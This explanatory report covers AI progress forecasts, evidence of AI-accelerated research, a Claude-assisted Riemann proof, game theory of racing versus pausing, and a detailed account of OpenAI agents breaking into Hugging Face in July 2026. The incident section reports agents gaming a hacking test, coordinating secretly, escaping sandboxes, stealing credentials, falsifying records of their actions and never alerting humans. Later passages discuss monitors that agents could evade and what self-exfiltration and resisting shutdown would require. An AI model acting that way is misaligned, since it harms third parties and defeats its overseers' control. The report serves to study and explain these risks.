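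The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China, and within a few years superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power. In the best-known forecast of very fast progress, then, superintelligence arrives by default, but one committee could change the result.

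Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario in February 2026 and found that the progress they could measure in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the committee would meet in early 2029 instead of October 2027. But in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that April, they estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, faster than the long-run trend.

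A discussion from August 2025 shows how quickly AI systems can reach a level that seemed out of reach. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model would get there in time. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours only a few months later.

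By the autumn of 2026, some people argued that AI progress was ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, while others used different measurements to argue that it was far behind. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it several months ahead, because one company seems to be improving its models at twice the old rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both are arguing about recursive self-improvement, which the scenario relies on.

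### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI that helps to build better AI won't necessarily make progress accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, and each takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before it. The next generations take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1, so progress keeps accelerating. If each generation takes 1.8 times as much work instead, the next ones take 14.4 months, then 17.3, then 20.7, so progress slows down even though AI speeds up research by the same factor.

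The best evidence of a speedup comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

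Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

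METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. dprkay refitted the same data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) as a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this matched quite well. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that more spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

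Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If employees really did 12 times as much useful work but the models improved only twice as fast, something else must be slowing the research, such as the time experiments take. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

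Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold for AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

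OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' estimated success rates on everyday research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

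Naam sees slow progress in the same company's data. By his estimate, OpenAI's systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's only on tasks of nine minutes, and OpenAI's figure has grown far more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

Both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But *b* falls from about 1.0 to 0.66, so the 80% horizon only rises from 13 minutes to 16. The fit is very rough because each curve has only two points, but it suggests the agents are getting better at long tasks without getting much more reliable at short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to researchers who can check its work, but it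 will struggle to run a research program alone.

METR also tested whether agents could improve an AI training method that people had already optimized. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. People in the contest had spent roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1%, so they might have achieved 4% with $10,000. All six models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

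### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If true, it would reveal much about how the prime numbers are distributed. Most mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

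Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified that the proof was valid and proved the right statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

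Mathematicians will take longer to accept the proof, since no one, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by December whether he qualifies. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Meanwhile, mathematicians are studying a 900-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

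Anthropic went public that same week, so it had a strong reason to want good news. The Lean checks let people confirm that the proof is correct without trusting the company. Claude's share of the work is harder to verify, because the evidence is Alpöge's own account. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence lab, takes the proof as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research, which he considers far easier than the Riemann hypothesis. But in the essay that The Free Press Journal describes, he calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and worry only about making it safe.

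His inference about research may be wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the skill behind the proof might resemble the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, or might hardly extend beyond math and coding. A model can use Lean to check within moments whether a step is valid, whereas a researcher who proposes a new way to train AI may need weeks of expensive experiments to find out whether it works. In one of the new tasks in METR's November update, published the same day as Alpöge's announcement, models had to design tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

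## The race between developers and the attempts to slow it

Rapid progress gives AI developers a reason to slow down, because research on safety takes time. It also gives them a reason not to, because a company that stops for a month loses more ground when its rivals are moving fast. The usual argument against stopping goes like this:

1. Whoever builds very powerful AI first will gain an enormous advantage.
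2. If we stop, somebody else will build it anyway.
3. So stopping would leave the world with the same dangers and give the advantage to somebody worse.

Governments say much the same about other governments. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who favors actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

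If the argument is sound, no single developer can change much by stopping, though all of them together could. But its second step is a prediction about how other people will behave, and since 2023 they have had several chances to confirm or disprove it.

### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country should race, but they set out the opposing case carefully. They define a country as racing when the goal of reaching AGI first drives nearly everything it does about AI. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow other countries' developers.

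Racing to build AGI makes sense if AGI is feasible soon, if it would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage* (enough power to dominate every other country), if it matters a great deal who gets that power, and if some rival is racing or soon will be. Many Americans who accept all this are worried about China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

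Supporters of racing can also argue that delay does harm, because it postpones the cures that AGI might bring and the capable systems that safety researchers may need to study and to use for some of their research.

A careful developer has a further reason to stay in the race. Suppose it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and its careless rival has a 30% chance. If the careful developer drops out and the rival takes two years longer to finish, the world gets two extra years but then faces three times the risk. Unless people use those years to reduce the rival's risk below 10%, the careful developer has made things worse by stopping. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasons similarly about countries. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls America's lead the best defense against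 "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

### When pausing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the race as a game between two players. Here are the payoffs to you after they have allowed for the dangers of racing, though only the order of the numbers matters much to them:

| | The other side pauses | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

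Racing is one point better for you whatever the other side does. The other side has the same payoffs, so you both race and get 1 each, although you would each get 3 if neither raced. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, so trusting the other side more would not help.

But the value of 4 for racing alone assumes that the country keeps control of the superintelligence it builds. If it loses control, the catastrophe will hit that country too. Suppose this possibility lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and let *p* be the chance that the other side pauses. Pausing is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 50%.

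A 5% risk of catastrophe is enough to have this effect if the catastrophe counts as −36, since 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 36 = 2. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than losing to a rival could easily choose such a number.

For other values of racing alone, the threshold is 1 divided by 4 minus that value:

| Value of racing alone | Pausing pays if the other side is this likely to pause |
|---|---|
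| 4 | Never |
| 3 | Never (a tie if it is certain to pause) |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only barely true, because with a payoff of 3, racing is still never worse than pausing, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side will race. To justify a pause, they also need the argument that one side can influence the other.

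They do have such an argument. So far *p* has been the same whatever you do, but your rival's choice may depend on yours. Suppose your rival is 80% likely to pause if you pause and only 30% likely to pause if you race. Even with 4 points for racing alone, pausing is now worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and racing is worth 4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9. In general, with the payoffs in the first table, pausing is better if it raises the chance that your rival pauses by more than about 33 percentage points. This works only if your rival can see what you are doing and has time to respond, so a country that trains its models in secret gives up this influence.

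### How a belief in inevitability can start a race

Fisher and Severini's warning that believing an outcome is inevitable can make it happen also applies to this game if racing alone is worth 2. Suppose each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pause, and speeches and essays lower that estimate to 40%. The estimate is now below the 50% threshold, so both sides race and get 1 each instead of pausing and getting 3 each.

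Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise worry that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that a country that races convinces its rival that it needs to race, even if the rival had no such plan. So a president who announces that his country will never slow down gives the other side a reason to race, even if he means it as a forecast.

### Doubts about the prize

The value of racing alone depends on how far ahead the winner would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with AI at level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. A 15-level lead is hard to get if the rival can steal the leader's models. They cite a five-level security scale on which a company needs level five to keep out the best-funded state hackers. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at security level two or three. A rival that is falling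 behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

A supporter of racing can reply that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it might. But such rapid change also makes the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems, and so lose its advantage.

Alignment would not make AGI safe either, because it would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list. A government could still use an obedient AGI to oppress people, and a frightened rival could still start a war to stop that government from getting one.

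Rendall and colleagues focus on three dangers for a country that races: its rival might win, the race might cause a war, and everybody might lose control of AI. War could start by mistake because AI is hard to measure. Each side can photograph the other's missiles, but they may disagree about whose AI is better, and both may go to war expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state that is falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as Dead Hand. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike can make a country quick to fire even if the fear is unjustified.

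Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety research benefits from more capable systems, but they think racing wastes this benefit. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. And much of their work is testing for dangerous behavior, which achieves little if the developer can't stop when a test finds it.

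Companies are clearly racing one another for customers, but it is uncertain whether countries are racing too. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought governments were not yet in a race to AGI, because they were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talented people still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away. They cite a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for the idea of such a race in China's public statements or in the evidence on its investment. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first. A government might race without saying so, but Americans who want to race because China is racing are relying on a claim that nobody has shown to be true.

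### Appeals and promises

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every developer to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

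No developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so by his account there was little to pause. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 2026, a later appeal to slow down, had no legal force either.

Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

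The new policy fits the payoffs above, because a company that promises to pause whatever happens invites its rivals to take the 4 points and leave it with 0. But rivals can also read the policy, and knowing that Anthropic will keep going if they are close behind makes them less likely to hold back.

### The stops of 2026

Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work, but because of incidents involving their own models rather than an agreement or an appeal. In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real organizations during tests.

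| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 |
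| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date announced |

OpenAI's first stop began on July 20, when it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could restart.

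OpenAI announced the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, and said that its largest training run was still on hold. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI says elsewhere that the pause did not halt all research.

The new precautions may have slowed OpenAI down more than the pause. It started using AI to monitor its models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access, and estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Over a year, that equals about 73 days of the models' own computing. If the monitors flag a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are supposed to pause whatever the model is doing.

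These precautions did not prevent the next incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to the company's statement in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and cut off internet access before it resumed training.

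Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI restarted training three weeks before announcing it on October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that a review they did earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

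GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had already built it. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), so OpenAI dropped the planned release. A developer earns nothing from a shelved model but can still learn from it.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic described pausing part of its training. By then it had been without its pledge to pause for six months, so a company can stop over a serious concern without a formal promise to do so. But Anthropic paused only the riskier part, and only for weeks.

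These stops show that a company can stop despite competition. But they are a poor test of the game above, because pausing alone for two weeks still leaves a company with far more than 0. OpenAI could expect to end up about two weeks behind where it would have been, and to avoid another embarrassing break-in. A year's pause would hurt it far more, and no company has tried one.

### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

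On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

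In terms of the game, this was encouraging news about *p*. Three men who run rival companies had said within days of one another that they would like to go slower. But they gave up very little by saying so, and none of them named a model he would not train or a date on which he would stop. Someone planning to race would also be glad to see his rivals slow down. The evaluators are the more useful part of the proposal because they could one day tell each company whether the others were keeping their word.

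Zuckerberg did not think the whole industry needed to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump was more dismissive, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. AP reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

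### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats discussed the technology's risks, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing.

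When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

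A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, it would help if American officials could quickly tell the Chinese government that it was an accident. But the two governments could explain such accidents to each other and still continue to race.

Trump told reporters on the last day of the summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts America's lead over China at at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. If he is right, that is a reason to think America could slow down and stay ahead. A country with a one-year lead could repeat OpenAI's 11-day pause more than 30 times before a rival that never paused caught up. But Trump seems to want the lead for its own sake, and leaders who think this way will find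 a reason to keep going whether their country is ahead or behind.

Before the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected and threatened to respond.

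The meeting produced friendly statements and one new understanding on AI. Afterward Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check it, and that they would still have to decide which operations count as major.

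They would also have to decide what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in a sense, but isn't really making the decision. Even a strict version of the rule would only limit how armies use AI and would not stop anyone from building a more powerful system.

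China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting between Xi and Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which reported no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure it "always remains under human control", Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

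This language is friendlier than Trump's, but Xi did not offer to slow down either. His government opposes the American chip restrictions, the main effort to slow Chinese AI. At the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said people had to be careful with it.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after reading Alexandr Wang's essay on the subject. She would need other members' votes to pass either measure.

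### What a longer pause would need

So far, individual companies have stopped parts of their work for weeks at a time, but rivals have never agreed to a limit on AI development and kept to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a lasting limit would need verification, so that each side can see what the other is doing, and enforcement, so that cheaters lose more than they gain.

The game gives a rough idea of how severe enforcement has to be. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that races alone gets 4 points. If sanctions take away one point, it still gets 3, and racing remains the better choice. If they take away two, pausing becomes the better choice once the other side is more than 50% likely to pause. Mild sanctions would therefore achieve nothing in this game. A country would also consider its chance of cheating without being caught. If inspectors would catch only 40% of cheats,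 the penalty has to be five points to have the same effect as a certain loss of two.

OpenAI's September pause shows how far away this kind of verification is. For three weeks after training resumed, a rival relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still in effect. This did no harm, because no rival had agreed to pause in return. Under a mutual agreement, three weeks of unannounced training could persuade the other side that the agreement was a trick.

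Countries might instead try to stop one another by force. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that great powers threaten to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, so as to deter it. The sabotage would start with covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, use missiles. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

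Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could gain time, but they doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train dangerous systems without huge data centers, and then there will be no obvious target. If companies learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes will be the only option left. A government could also attack a building because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

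The outlook is more hopeful if the players face the same choice many times. Suppose two countries decide every few months whether to pause, and each pauses until the other races, then races forever. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 once, and then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating leaves it worse off on average as long as the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Short pauses that both sides could verify would be a low-risk way to start, since neither would lose much if the other cheated.

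But this works only if a government that cheats must still deal with its rivals afterward. A government that expects its next model to give it permanent control over its rivals has no reason to worry about how they will respond later. The more widely people believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will win everything, the harder it will be to build trust in small steps.

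## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026 because its AI agents had broken into another company. For at least 11 days the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and then OpenAI shut them down. So people can lose control of AI systems in a limited sense and then regain it.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI kept the agents off the internet and turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

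Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in software they shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

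| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over the shared software, and take it offline |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet again within about a day |
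| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 19 | OpenAI gets another alert and starts stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the experimental models |

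OpenAI learned almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same break-in, each from its own side. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

The agents don't seem to have meant any harm to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face thought the aim was to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but expected OpenAI to check whether they had obtained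 it honestly. OpenAI didn't check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

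These findings have unusual limitations. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI alone chose the dates the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

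### What people could undo

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for many internal systems. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems and began rebuilding the cluster they had compromised. It reported no effect on customer data.

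Control can be fully recoverable even when some of the damage isn't. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't guarantee that nobody kept a copy of private data. The agents had moved some of Hugging Face's private data through public pages, where other people could in principle have found it.

### Four degrees of losing control

Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, nobody lost control in July. But the definition puts an agent that disobeys for a minute in the same category as one that hides for a month, so it helps to distinguish four degrees:

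1. A system acts outside its instructions.
2. Its operators don't notice.
3. They notice but can't stop it.
4. Nobody can ever stop it.

The July incident reached the second degree. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, but attacked another company instead. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, and took another week to connect it to its own agents.

OpenAI had already seen several parts of the problem without recognizing how serious it was. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand that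 agents were working together.

OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it tried, but shutting everything down took days. On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By July 23 staff had reported that all work involving the experimental family of models was over, but they later found another copy and shut it down on July 29.

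Whether anyone can stop an AI system depends partly on who is trying. Hugging Face was in a weaker position than OpenAI. It could lock the agents out of its own systems, but it could not switch them off, and for a week it didn't know who was running them. If their owner had been a criminal group in another country, Hugging Face might have had to keep defending itself indefinitely.

### What a permanent loss would require

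The agents ran commands on several companies' computers, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's own, so the agents could do nothing more once OpenAI stopped running the models. To make a loss of control permanent, a system would need at least three things that these agents lacked.

The model would have to keep running outside its developer's computers, which means copying out its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and without which a model can't run. OpenAI's detailed account of what the agents took does not mention any weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill a one-terabyte file, about 1,400 times as large as the 731-megabyte file that agents took from a Hugging Face user's account. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which would slow a theft but not make it impossible.

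It would also need its own resources. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. The system would need about $770 a day to rent a server with eight of these chips at $4 per chip per hour. The July agents ran on computing budgets that OpenAI gave them, and used accounts whose owners had accidentally exposed their credentials.

Finally, it would have to resist people's attempts to shut it down, by hiding, making more copies or defending the ones it had. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of this. Agents put a lot of work into falsifying records of their own actions, and at least 96 succeeded in small tests, but they were trying to fool the automatic scoring rather than people. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents.

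But a project can outlast the agents working on it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, which directed much of the work. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. For the project to continue this way, OpenAI had to keep launching new agents.

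The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested frontier models on some of the skills an AI would need to spread by copying itself. Their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests were controlled and covered each skill separately, and the institute cautions that success doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions. In earlier tests, from 2025, models could rent computers and get past simple security to copy model weights, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

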